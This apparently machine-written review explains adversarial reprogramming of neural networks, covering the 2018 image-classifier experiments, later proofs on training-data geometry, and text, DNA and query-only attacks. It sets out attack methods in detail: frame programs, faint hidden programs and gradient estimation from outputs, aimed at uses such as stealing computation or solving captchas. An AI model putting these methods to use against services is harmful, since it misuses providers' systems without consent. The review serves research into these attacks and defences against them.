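# Adversarial reprogramming of neural networks and the role of training data geometry

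## Changing what a network does through its input

Adversarial reprogramming makes a neural network carry out a task that its builders never gave it, without altering the network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training uses examples to set the weights, which usually stay fixed afterwards. A photo service, for example, runs the same network on every picture its customers upload. Someone outside the service cannot edit the weights, but can choose the picture and interpret the returned label in any way. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that this can be enough to give the network a new task. Fixed patterns in the input made photograph classifiers count squares and read handwritten digits.

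For some years, nobody could explain when adversarial reprogramming would work. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) gave the first proofs, with two main results. Untrained networks with random weights can be reprogrammed, but long training on data with a certain geometry can prevent a network from being reprogrammed, at least for a large family of tasks. The geometry of the training data can therefore affect what an attacker is later able to do with the network, because of some fairly elementary facts about how networks weigh their inputs.

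### The scheme

Call the network under attack the source network, and write F for the function it computes. Its original task might be to name the object in a photograph. The outsider wants answers to a new task G, perhaps naming a handwritten digit. Since the inputs and outputs of the two tasks do not match, the outsider needs two converters. An input mapping turns each new-task input into something F accepts, and a label mapping turns F's output into a new-task answer. Reprogramming succeeds when

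label mapping ∘ F ∘ input mapping ≈ G

where ∘ means "applied after", so that the line runs from right to left: convert the input, run the source network, translate the result.

This definition is meaningful only if the two mappings are limited. Otherwise, an outsider who already had a good digit reader could put it inside the input mapping and have it submit a stock photo of a cat for every 3 and a dog for every 7, and F would contribute nothing to reading the digits. Englert and Lazić describe the mappings of the original attack as simple and computationally inexpensive. The standard choice is an additive program, a fixed pattern p that the input mapping adds to every new-task input x, giving x → p + x. (If x is smaller than the inputs F expects, the outsider first pads it with zeros.) The label mapping is often a table that pairs some of the old labels with the new answers. The pairing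 can be arbitrary because p is chosen to make F output the old label paired with the correct new answer.

The outsider can find p by gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks. Gradient descent requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the current outputs fit the desired ones. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each adjustable number rose a little. Gradient descent moves every adjustable number a small step against its gradient, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Ordinary training adjusts the weights, whereas reprogramming keeps them fixed and adjusts the entries of p. The loss in reprogramming measures how far the translated outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples from the new task.

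This recipe requires gradients, which an attacker needs the model's weights to compute. Elsayed and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the weights, which is called white-box access. Many companies offer their models only as services, so an attacker has query-only access and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US standards institute NIST, lists query access among the capabilities of attackers, along with control over the training set, the model or the source code. An attacker with query-only access has to work out from the outputs which changes to p would help, and this takes many queries.

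### What sets it apart from other attacks

An ordinary adversarial example causes a network to give one wrong answer. Elsayed and colleagues mention an attacker who alters a photo of a damaged car so that an insurer's model overestimates the claim. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on many inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found patterns, almost invisible to the eye, that caused leading classifiers to mislabel most natural images they were added to.

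Like a universal perturbation, reprogramming uses one pattern p for all inputs, but the attacker wants correct answers to a different question. Once p exists, it also works on inputs whose answers the attacker does not know. This makes it useful, because an attacker who had to compute each answer beforehand would gain little from the source network. The pattern also does not have to be small. An attacker who wants a stop sign misread has to leave it looking like a stop sign, whereas a reprogrammed input can look like static unless the attacker has a reason to hide the change.

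Transfer learning, the usual way to reuse a network, has much the same aim as reprogramming but allows more changes to the network. Its most common form, fine-tuning, continues training some or all of the weights on examples of the new task, whereas reprogramming changes none of them. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Reprogrammability* that the number of parameters to train in reprogramming therefore depends on the size of the new task's inputs and outputs, and hardly at all on the size of the network. They treat reprogramming as a method of adaptation, though the mathematics is the same when the network's owner doesn't approve. They group it with the prompting of language models, which also redirects a fixed model through its input.

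Elsayed and colleagues were concerned with reprogramming that a network's provider has not approved. The most direct harm they named is theft of computation. After finding p, an outsider only has to add it to each input and look up each returned label, while the provider's machines do nearly all the calculating. For example, a program could make an online photo service's image classifier solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so that a spammer can open accounts in bulk. They considered it more serious that an outsider might use a service for a task its provider forbids on ethical grounds. They also imagined AI assistants being turned into spies or spam bots. In 2018 all of these were possibilities inferred from laboratory results on image classifiers, and it was not yet known whether the attack would work beyond images.

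The same general pattern appeared earlier in computer security as parasitic computing, in which an outsider uses the ordinary rules of network communication to make other people's machines solve a problem. One demonstration exploited the checksum that web servers use to test whether a message arrived intact. The sender put a candidate solution to a logic puzzle in each message, arranged so that only correct solutions would pass the test. Any server that replied had therefore confirmed a solution without its owner's knowledge.

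Hackers' exploits are the other precedent. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes how attackers use only crafted input data to string together pieces of code already present in a target. The pieces act as the instructions of an unplanned computer inside the target, a "weird machine", and the input is its program. Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that the target can perform computations its designers thought impossible. A successful program p proves something similar about a source network. The comparison is limited because, as Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge, reprogramming stays within the network's own arithmetic and gives no access to the computer that runs it.

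### Why adding a pattern to a linear model is not enough

It is not obvious that adding a constant pattern could ever change a network's task, and for the simplest models it cannot. A linear model has a list of weights w, one for each coordinate of the input, and outputs the inner product w·x: multiply each coordinate by its weight and add up the results. With an additive program the output becomes

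w·(p + x) = w·p + w·x

The term w·p is the same for every input, so it shifts all the outputs by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the threshold between "yes" and "no". The term w·x, in which the model weighs the input's coordinates against each other, is unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues made this argument for a program placed beside the input rather than added to it, and the algebra gives the same result.

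A linear model with weights w = (1, 1) takes images of two pixels, each either light (1) or dark (−1), and outputs "yes" when the pixels sum to more than zero. This works well for its original task, telling an all-light image from an all-dark one. An outsider wants to use the model to tell whether the second pixel is light, by adding the same p to every image. The images (1, −1) and (−1, 1) need different answers, but the output is w·p + 0 for both, whatever p is. No label mapping can help, since it receives the same number in both cases.

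An attacker who only wants to cause mistakes does not have this problem with a linear model. A large enough w·p pushes every input to the same side of the threshold, which may make half the answers wrong. Ordinary adversarial attacks can therefore do well by treating a network as approximately linear, while reprogramming has to exploit its nonlinearity.

### How a ReLU network gives the program something to change

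The networks in the 2022 proofs depart from linearity in the mildest way available. Their building block is the ReLU neuron, short for "rectified linear unit". It computes an inner product like a linear model, and then replaces any negative result with zero. A two-layer network has a row of k such neurons and adds up their outputs with a second set of weights:

N(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₖ·max(0, wₖ·x)

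Here wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j, and aⱼ is the number by which the network multiplies that neuron's output.

When an outsider adds p, neuron j receives wⱼ·p + wⱼ·x. As before, the program contributes only a constant, but now each neuron gets its own constant. If that constant is negative enough, the neuron outputs zero for every input of the new task, so its weights have no effect on the output. The neurons that stay on add up to a linear model whose weights are the sum of aⱼwⱼ over those neurons. The program can thus change how the network weighs x by determining which neurons stay on.

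Two neurons are enough to show this. Let w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and a₁ = a₂ = 1, so that each neuron responds to one pixel. As before, any output above zero means "yes" and zero means "no". The table compares this network with the linear model, where c = w·p.

| Image x | Linear model, any p | ReLU network, p = (0, 0) | ReLU network, p = (−2, 0) | ReLU network, p = (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
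| (1, 1) | c + 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | c − 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no program, the ReLU network outputs "yes" if at least one pixel is light. The program (−2, 0) makes the first neuron's input −1 or −3, so that neuron always outputs zero and the network's output depends only on the second pixel, as the outsider's task requires. The program (0, −2) makes the output depend only on the first pixel, and neither program changes the weights.

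A network with k neurons has up to 2ᵏ patterns of on and off, so larger networks can make many more patterns available to a program. Depth can also increase the number, and Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which the number of distinct output patterns along a single line through input space could grow exponentially with the number of layers. Having more patterns doesn't guarantee that a useful combination exists for a given task, or that gradient descent on p will find it. Both depend on the source network's weights.

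### Many solutions, and the one that training picks

The original task usually does not determine those weights. Networks tend to have more weights than training examples, and *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) notes that many different networks then fit the training data exactly, even when the labels are random. The network that training produces depends heavily on the algorithm and its starting point. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach one particular solution among the many that fit. It has drawn much research because, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, most of the solutions that fit do badly on new data, yet gradient-based training seems biased toward ones that do well.

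*Deep learning* (2021) sets out the simplest case, a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error. Suppose the only training example is the input (2, 1) with target 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (2, 1). The gradient is always a multiple of the training input, so gradient descent starting from (0, 0) can only move along the direction (2, 1). It stops at the weights (2, 1), the exact solution with the smallest length. Starting from (0, 10) instead, it stops at (−2, 9), the exact solution nearest to that start. This preference for short or nearby weights comes from how gradient descent moves, not from any term in the loss.

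This choice can determine whether an outsider can reprogram the network, because new-task inputs combined with a program may lie far from anything in the training data. If the training set for the two-pixel images held only the all-light image, labelled "yes", and the all-dark one, labelled "no", the ReLU network in the table would fit both. So would a second network of the same size in which both neurons have the weights (½, ½), and it would give the same outputs as the first on those images, 2 and 0. But because the second network's neurons have identical weights, a program can only switch them on or off together, and the images (1, −1) and (−1, 1) again receive equal outputs under every p. The outsider's task is therefore impossible on the second network, as it was on the linear model, though it is possible on the first.

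The protection result of Englert and Lazić depends on this contrast. It applies to orthogonally separable data, in which any two inputs of the same class have a positive inner product and any two of different classes have an inner product of zero or less. The all-light and all-dark images are a small example. On such data, long training by gradient descent with very small steps aligns every neuron that still affects the output with one of two directions, one for each class (the maximum-margin vectors). A program can still move the thresholds of these neurons, but it has very few different weighings to choose from. For a large family of new tasks, under a mild condition on their difficulty, the accuracy of even the best program then falls towards that of random guessing as the number of input coordinates grows.

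## The first attacks on image classifiers, 2018

Elsayed and colleagues tried their attack on six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled pictures. They took the trained weights from a public library. The networks were Inception and ResNet designs and classified 76% to 80% of photographs correctly. The researchers gave each network three new tasks: counting squares, reading handwritten digits and classifying very small photographs.

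### One frame for every image

The source networks take large colour images, 299 pixels wide and high in the counting experiment. Each pixel consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, one per colour. The images of the new tasks are much smaller, at most 36 pixels wide, so Elsayed and colleagues put each one in the centre of a large image and used the space around it for the program. The program therefore looks like a picture frame, and its formula is

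P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for each colour value in the large image. M is a mask of the same shape, with 0 where the small image goes and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1 (0.5 becomes about 0.46, and 3 becomes about 0.995). Gradient descent can therefore move the entries of W as far as it likes without producing an illegal pixel value. Since tanh(0) = 0, the program is exactly zero in the centre. The input that goes to the network is

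X_adv = X̃ + P

where X̃ is the small image padded with zeros to full size. A digit 28 pixels wide covers less than 1% of a 299-pixel image, which leaves 265,851 adjustable numbers in the frame. The attack does not need the mask. Elsayed and colleagues used it to make the program's effect easier to see.

The frame changes how the network processes the digit without changing any of the digit's pixels. Convolutional networks like these apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and each filter normally adds the same constant, its bias, at every position. Adding a program amounts to changing the first layer's biases, except that the constant can then differ from place to place. But a first-layer filter that covers only digit pixels gets no constant from the frame. The frame can therefore affect how the network processes the digit only where filters straddle the border and in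 later layers, whose neurons respond to increasingly large patches of the image. There the two signals mix, and the network's nonlinearity lets one change the effect of the other, which could not happen in a linear model.

Elsayed and colleagues assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten answers of the new task. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses the same mapping and lists the labels in order: tench, goldfish, white shark, tiger shark, hammerhead, electric ray, stingray, cock, hen and ostrich. The reprogrammed classifier should label a handwritten 0 as a tench, a 1 as a goldfish, and a 9 as an ostrich.

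The frame comes from minimising this loss over the training images of the new task:

loss(W) = −log Pr(h(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

Here y is the correct answer, h(y) is the ImageNet label paired with it, and Pr is the probability the network gives to that label. The first term is large when the network gives the desired label a low probability. The second term, weighted by a small number λ, penalizes large entries in W to keep the frame from fitting the training images too closely.

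To classify a handwritten 4, the attacker copies its 28 × 28 grey values into all three colour channels and places the frame around it. The network returns 1,000 probabilities, including one for hammerhead, the label assigned to 4. If an early version of the frame gives hammerhead a probability of 2%, the first term of the loss is −log 0.02, or about 3.9. The attacker backpropagates the gradient through the fixed layers to the pixels and then to W, and adjusts W. If hammerhead later reaches 90%, this term falls to about 0.1.

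The same frame has to push 4s towards the label "hammerhead" and 7s towards "cock", so it must make the network's output depend on the shape in the centre. A frame that raised the probability of "hammerhead" for every image would be useless, because it would raise the loss on 7s. Once the frame works reliably, the attacker can read every "hammerhead" as a 4.

Finding the frame takes far more computation than using it. At the published settings for Inception V3, the digit frame took 60,000 steps with 400 images each, which is 24 million images, or 400 passes through the training set. The attacker has the weights and can do this on a private copy of the network. The attack is therefore worthwhile as theft of computation only if the attacker goes on to process a very large number of images. The method is not difficult. In a guest post on a blog by Cambridge security researchers, Shepherd notes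 that Elsayed and colleagues released no code but told their reviewers that "one can perform this attack with ease", and that several other people's implementations are on GitHub.

### What the reprogrammed networks could do

The counting task used 36 × 36 pixel images with one to ten white squares placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. The digits came from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The small photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32 × 32 pixel images. The table gives the accuracy of each reprogrammed network in percent, measured on test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the two "shuffled" columns, Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the new-task images. In the last column, the source network had random weights.

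| Source network | Squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Shuffled MNIST | Shuffled CIFAR-10 | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 69.1 | 97.1 | 55.8 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 97.2 | 56.2 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 67.2 | 96.8 | 55.1 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.3 | 62.1 | 96.9 | 56.2 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 96.8 | 56.1 | 17.6 |
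| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 95.0 | 58.6 | 97.2 | 56.1 | 93.3 |

The counting scores are the highest but the least informative. Sixteen grid positions allow only 58,650 arrangements of one to ten squares. Elsayed and colleagues tested on 100,000 random images, so many must have been repeats, and nearly all had probably appeared while the frame was being optimised. Counting identical squares is also an easy task, since each extra square changes the total brightness by the same amount. The result does show that a frame can link ten outputs of a photograph classifier to a task the classifier was not built for.

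MNIST is a better test because its test images were not used to train the frame. All six networks classified between 95.0% and 97.5% of them correctly, almost the same as on the training images, so the frames had not just memorised examples.

CIFAR-10 was harder, with test accuracies of 58.6% to 69.1%, where guessing would give 10%. Elsayed and colleagues compare this to the accuracy of a typical fully connected network, which has no convolutional filters. That is modest for networks that can already distinguish a thousand kinds of objects, so a frame evidently lets an attacker use some of a network's abilities, but far from all of them.

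The frames also looked different for Inception networks and ResNets. Those for ResNets tended to have a coarse, slowly varying texture whatever the new task was. Elsayed and colleagues inferred that the way a program works depends partly on the network's architecture, but nobody had yet shown what any of these frames did inside a network.

### Digits that no longer look like digits

One explanation of these results comes from transfer learning. Training on photographs gives a network detectors for edges, curves and textures. Handwritten digits also have edges and curves, so the frame may only have to redirect existing detectors. Elsayed and colleagues favoured this explanation in the 2018 preprint because they thought the new tasks were similar enough to ImageNet for the program to benefit from the similarity.

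In the 2019 conference version, Elsayed and colleagues tested this view by scrambling the pixels of the MNIST digits, which removes every edge and curve. The scramble has to be the same for all digits, since otherwise little more than overall brightness would remain to tell them apart. The scrambled digits are scatters of light and dark dots in which certain positions tend to be light for a 4 and others for a 7. Accuracy stayed between 96.8% and 97.2%, and four of the six networks did slightly better on scrambled digits than on normal ones, which suggests that the frame did not need the shapes.

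On CIFAR-10, scrambling did lower accuracy on every network, by 13 points on Inception V3 but by only about 2 on ResNet V2 50, and all six ended up within about a point of each other, near 56%. This makes sense if the networks' filters helped with intact photographs but not with scrambled ones. The scores were again comparable to those of fully connected networks, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. The drop may be an underestimate, because Elsayed and colleagues tuned the optimiser separately for each network in the scrambled runs.

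They concluded that similarity between the old and the new data "does not completely explain" reprogramming. The word "completely" is justified, since the CIFAR-10 figures show that spatial structure clearly helps when it is present. But the MNIST result is hard to reconcile with any account in which the frame mainly reuses shape detectors. That result also made it plausible that an attacker could reprogram an image network to process data that are not images.

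### Small, faint and hidden programs

A photo service might notice a stream of digits surrounded by coloured static, so Elsayed and colleagues tested how far they could reduce the program on Inception V3, still with MNIST as the new task. They first made the frame smaller. The network classified 96% of the digits correctly when the program covered 55% of the pixels, 95% when it covered 24%, and 83% when it covered 5%.

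They also kept the program at full size but made it faint, by limiting how far it could move any pixel. The limits were 10%, 6% and 3% of the pixel values, and at such levels a person can barely see the pattern. The most elaborate version hid the digit as well:

P_X = α · tanh(shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M))

X_adv = clip(X_photo + P_X, −1, 1)

The shuffle scatters the digit's pixels across the image and moves the holes in the mask to match. Multiplying by α then shrinks the digit and the program together. If α is 0.1, no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1. The result is added to an ImageNet photograph, the same one for every digit, and "clip" cuts off any value outside the allowed range. The final image looks like the photograph to a person, but the network's label for it corresponds to the digit.

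Accuracy ranged from 77% to 96% across the faint and the hidden programs. Hiding the task reduces accuracy somewhat but does not stop the attack. Elsayed and colleagues picked the photograph at random and used a simple shuffle, and they expected that better choices of both would make the attack more effective and harder to detect.

### Why adversarial training did not help

In 2018 the most common defense against adversarial examples was adversarial training. During training, developers keep generating slightly altered photographs that the network misclassifies and add them to the training data with the correct labels. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an Inception V3 trained this way to classify MNIST digits. It classified 97.52% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.53% for a reprogrammed Inception V3 without adversarial training.

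The frame for the adversarially trained network got 100,000 optimisation steps instead of the 60,000 in the other run, with fewer images per step and a weaker penalty on large entries. It may have been somewhat harder to find, and the final scores would not measure that difficulty. Adversarial training still failed as a defence, since an attacker can run some extra steps.

The failure is not surprising, because adversarial training restricts a network's behaviour only close to its training photographs. A photograph of a tench should still get the label "tench" after a small change, but a digit in a frame of static is not close to any photograph. Elsayed and colleagues point to the size of the program, which can be large, whereas ordinary adversarial changes are small. In the conference version they add that such defences may be specific to the original data and not carry over to data from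 the new task. They also note that the attacker's goal is different. Adversarial training penalizes particular mistakes, but a handwritten 4 has no correct ImageNet label, so labelling it "hammerhead" is not a mistake of the kind the training covered.

These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment does not show how much each factor contributed. Testing a faint program against the adversarially trained network would have been informative because it would have removed the advantage of size. The reported faint programs ran only against an ordinary Inception V3.

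### The puzzle of the untrained networks

In the last experiment, which had the longest influence, Elsayed and colleagues gave the same six architectures random weights and tried to reprogram them for MNIST. Five reached accuracies of only 10% to 45%. Inception-ResNet V2 scored 11.35% and ResNet V2 152 scored 10.32%. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones and 1,032 twos, so these are exactly the scores a network would get by labeling every image "1" or every image "2", respectively.

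ResNet V2 50 was the exception. With random weights it reached 93.3%, less than two points below the 95.0% of its trained version.

Elsayed and colleagues were surprised that reprogramming mostly failed on random networks, because these networks are known to have a rich structure. Theoretical work had shown that very wide ones can perform tasks without any training of the weights in their intermediate layers, and others had used random networks to generate images. Elsayed and colleagues concluded from the failures that the original task matters for reprogramming. They wrote in the preprint that the finding "suggests" this, and in the conference version that it "demonstrates" it. They used the stronger word even though the conference version also contains the results on scrambled digits, which had weakened the most obvious reason why the original task should matter.

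The evidence does not show that reprogramming depends on what a network has learned about photographs. Every trained network in the study had learned the same original task, ImageNet classification, so the study compared only training with no training. Training changes more than what a network learns about photographs. It also tends to leave the weights at sizes that let signals pass through all the layers without becoming too large or too small. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that random networks may do badly "for simple reasons, such as poor scaling of network weights at initialization".

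Poor scaling could easily make a network give the same answer to every input. If each layer halved the difference between two inputs, fifty layers would shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and a 4 and a 7 would be practically identical at the output. The three ResNets fit this idea at least loosely, since the untrained accuracy falls from 93.3% with 50 layers to 17.6% with 101 and 10.3% with 152. Three networks are limited evidence, but a lack of knowledge of photographs would not easily explain the pattern, because none of the three had any. Englert and Lazić later got good results from untrained networks by suitably initialising their batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network.

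The experiments by Elsayed and colleagues also could not determine why some scores were low, including the weak CIFAR-10 results. Either no good program exists for the network, which is a limit of expressivity, or gradient descent failed to find one, which is a limit of trainability. The 93.3% on ResNet V2 50 proves that a good program exists for at least one large untrained network, whereas the five low scores prove only that this optimiser, at these settings, did not find one. The single success should therefore have counted for more than the five failures in assessing the general claim that a network needs training before anyone can reprogram it.

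Later papers mostly cited the failures. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with two other architectures, AlexNet and EfficientNet. After reprogramming, the networks trained on ImageNet both classified about 90% of MNIST digits correctly, while those with random weights reached only 20.5% and 11.8% respectively. The untrained EfficientNet had scored the same 11.8% before the attack, with the digits surrounded by plain zeros, so optimising the frame had gained nothing. Its accuracy on handwritten Chinese digits also stayed the same, at 9.0%. These figures again suggest a network whose output barely responds to its input, but Zheng and colleagues took them as further evidence that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* still repeated this view in November 2022, five months after Englert and Lazić had published a proof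 and experiments against it.

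## New domains, query-only access and first explanations, 2018–2021

Elsayed and colleagues had the weights of every network they attacked, and all their new tasks used images. By 2021, other researchers had reprogrammed text classifiers, made image classifiers sort DNA sequences, and run the attack on commercial services that return only outputs. Researchers still did not know what a source network and a new task need to have in common for reprogramming to work. The first two attempts to explain this appeared in 2021.

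### Rewriting text token by token

A text classifier receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or characters from a fixed vocabulary. Because tokens are discrete, an attacker can't add a pattern to them or adjust them in small steps by gradient descent. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the additive program with a learned mapping that rewrites each token of the new task as a token from the source network's vocabulary.

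The simplest such mapping is a fixed substitution, in which every "r" becomes the same word. It did much worse than mappings that also take neighbouring tokens into account. A full translation model could do more, but it would cost about as much as a new classifier, and the attacker would gain nothing from the source network. Neekhara and colleagues settled on a window of five tokens. A table θ holds one adjustable number for each combination of a place in the window, a token t that can stand there and a token s that the mapping could write. The score of a candidate s is the sum of five entries:

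score(s) = θ[1, t₁, s] + θ[2, t₂, s] + … + θ[5, t₅, s]

To rewrite the "r" in "Murphy", the mapping adds up the table entries for "M", "u", "r", "p" and "h", which gives a score for each word known to the target network, a classifier that sorts questions by type. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, and the mapping draws the output word at random from these. The table covers five character positions, the 66 characters used in the surnames and the 1,205 words the classifier knows, so it has 5 × 66 × 1,205 = 397,650 entries. Once they are set, rewriting a name takes only look-ups. One trained mapping turned "Murphy" into "world live exp city What university All is off". The classifier labelled this as a question about a location, and the attackers had paired that label with "Scottish".

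Training the table is harder because choosing a token is a discrete step with no gradient. With white-box access, Neekhara and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax trick to get around this. During training, the source network receives a blend of tokens instead of a single one, such as half "city", a third "world" and the rest other tokens. The proportions vary smoothly with θ, so gradients can pass through them. Gradually lowering a "temperature" setting brings each blend close to a single token.

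With query-only access, they assumed that the attacker sees labels but no probabilities. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. The attacker draws a rewritten sequence s for an input t, submits it, and sets a reward r of 1 if the returned label is the right one and −1 if it is not. The update is

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(s | t)

where π(s | t) is the probability that the mapping turns t into s, and α is a small step size. This gradient involves only the attacker's own table, so the attacker needs nothing from inside the source network. If the mapping wrote "city" with a probability of 0.2 and the answer was right, the five entries behind "city" each rise by 0.8α and those behind the other candidates fall. After a wrong answer the changes have the opposite sign. The method is noisy because the whole sequence gets one reward, even if only two of its tokens mattered. Neekhara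 and colleagues restricted the output to the 1,000 most frequent tokens when the vocabulary was large, and found that the training needed careful tuning.

The table gives test accuracies in percent for nine of their fifteen combinations. An LSTM reads tokens in order while keeping a memory, a Bi-LSTM does this in both directions, and a CNN slides small filters over the text. When used as new tasks, the surname dataset has five language classes, the question dataset six question types, and the Arabic tweet dataset two sentiment classes.

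| Source network | Original task → new task | Query-only | White-box | White-box, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Questions → surnames | 80.96 | 97.03 | 44.33 |
| LSTM | Surnames → questions | 68.56 | 95.23 | 28.23 |
| LSTM | Film reviews → Arabic tweets | 80.75 | 88.25 | 50.50 |
| Bi-LSTM | Questions → surnames | 93.51 | 99.66 | 63.14 |
| Bi-LSTM | Surnames → questions | 94.96 | 97.15 | 80.01 |
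| Bi-LSTM | Film reviews → Arabic tweets | 83.25 | 86.75 | 84.00 |
| CNN | Questions → surnames | 88.90 | 99.22 | 93.06 |
| CNN | Surnames → questions | 71.03 | 97.61 | 33.45 |
| CNN | Film reviews → Arabic tweets | 84.00 | 87.00 | 84.25 |

White-box reprogramming came close to the accuracy of the same architectures trained directly on the new tasks, which was about 99.8% on surnames, 97% to 98% on questions and 87% to 89% on tweets. Query-only attacks always did worse, by 2 to 27 points.

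Neekhara and colleagues took the last column as evidence that the original training matters. To support this, they trained a one-layer classifier with the same five-token window. It reached 71.5% on surnames and 74.8% on tweets, less than the reprogrammed trained networks, so the source networks must have contributed something. But an untrained CNN also beat the classifier by a wide margin, reaching 93.1% on surnames and 84.3% on tweets, so a network can evidently contribute a lot without any training. The untrained LSTMs did fail, but Neekhara and colleagues acknowledged that poor scaling of the weights might be the reason, as Elsayed and colleagues had for images.

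### Image classifiers that read DNA

In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues made networks trained on ImageNet photographs classify text and DNA. They gave each token its own square tile of coloured pixels and arranged the tiles in reading order in a 384 × 384-pixel image. One task was finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and those they cut out, in sequences of 60 DNA letters. The image holds 64 tiles, each with 48 × 48 pixels and three colour channels. The four DNA letters therefore require 4 × 48 × 48 × 3 = 27,648 adjustable numbers, not counting a filler tile for unused places. Because pixel values are continuous, an attacker who has the network's weights can find the tiles by gradient descent.

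Every copy of a letter has the same tile, regardless of position. The mapping alone therefore cannot encode that a G comes right before a T, and the source network has to extract this from the arrangement of the tiles. This makes the DNA tasks more informative about the network's contribution than the text tasks. On film reviews, a classifier that uses only word frequencies reached 88.5%, compared with 85.6% for a reprogrammed ResNet-50, so the tiles may account for most of the accuracy there by making favourable and unfavourable words look different. On splice junctions, letter frequencies gave 51.4% and frequencies of short letter combinations gave 72.2%, while the four reprogrammed image classifiers reached between 92.0% and 95.3%.

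The best of them was a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It also beat a Bi-LSTM trained from scratch on the same DNA data, which reached 93.3%, though the difference was only about ten of the 490 test sequences. On another DNA task, predicting whether a 500-letter sequence wraps around a certain protein, the Bi-LSTM did better, by 86.8% to 82.6%. When the tiles were hidden as faint changes to a photograph, with no pixel changed by more than a tenth of its range, the vision transformer's accuracy barely fell on splice junctions but dropped 6 points on the protein task.

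The label mapping assigned ten ImageNet labels to each answer and used the highest of their ten scores. Once the tiles are ready, an attacker needs only the top label for each input, because that label belongs to one of the answers. With a learned label mapping, even three ImageNet labels were enough to sort texts into 14 topics. The attacker also does little computation. For a 500-token input, laying the tiles took 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while a Bi-LSTM took 162.

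Results for random weights were again uneven. On splice junctions, an untrained Inception V3 reached 91.2% after reprogramming, 4 points below the trained version, while untrained ResNet-50 and EfficientNet networks stayed near 50%. On film reviews, the untrained vision transformer was the best of all the networks. All the untrained CNNs did worse than their trained versions, which Neekhara and colleagues stressed was consistent with the 2018 results.

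### Paying by the query

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, reprogrammed image classifiers using only queries, by estimating gradients from the outputs. They describe the earlier text attack as white-box only, although it had a query-only version. Their method needs the score of each label, which is more than REINFORCE needs. However, the scores let the attacker detect small improvements that leave the top label unchanged.

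Let f(W) be the loss on the new task, where W holds the d adjustable numbers that determine the frame around the image. The attacker picks a random direction U of length 1, moves W a small distance β along it, and computes

estimate = d · [f(W + βU) − f(W)] / β · U

The fraction is the slope of the loss along U. Suppose d is 2 and the true gradient is (3, 1). The direction (1, 0) has slope 3 and gives the estimate 2 · 3 · (1, 0) = (6, 0), while (0, 1) has slope 1 and gives (0, 2). Neither estimate equals the true gradient, but their average does. With random directions, the average approaches the true gradient as the number of directions, q, grows.

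For a 299 × 299-pixel colour image, W has 268,203 entries, but Tsai and colleagues used only 25 to 65 directions per step for their medical tasks, so a single estimate is mostly noise. The errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while the small component that reduces the loss accumulates. Each step requires q + 1 queries for every image in the batch.

They also assigned several source labels to each new class and averaged their probabilities. If tench, goldfish and hammerhead all stand for "autism" and the network gives them 30%, 20% and 10%, "autism" scores 20%. Choosing labels that the network already tended to give to images of that class improved accuracy by another 3 to 5 points over choosing labels at random.

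The new tasks were medical, with few examples. One was to recognise autism from 200 × 200 tables of how strongly the activity in different brain regions correlates. The others were to grade eye damage from diabetes and to tell apart seven types of skin cancer. These are the test accuracies in percent for ResNet-50:

| New task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | White-box reprogramming | Query-only reprogramming |
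|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 51.55 | 52.88 | 72.99 | 70.33 |
| Diabetic eye damage | 73.44 | 76.63 | 80.48 | 79.33 |
| Skin cancer | 72.10 | 76.90 | 82.05 | 81.71 |

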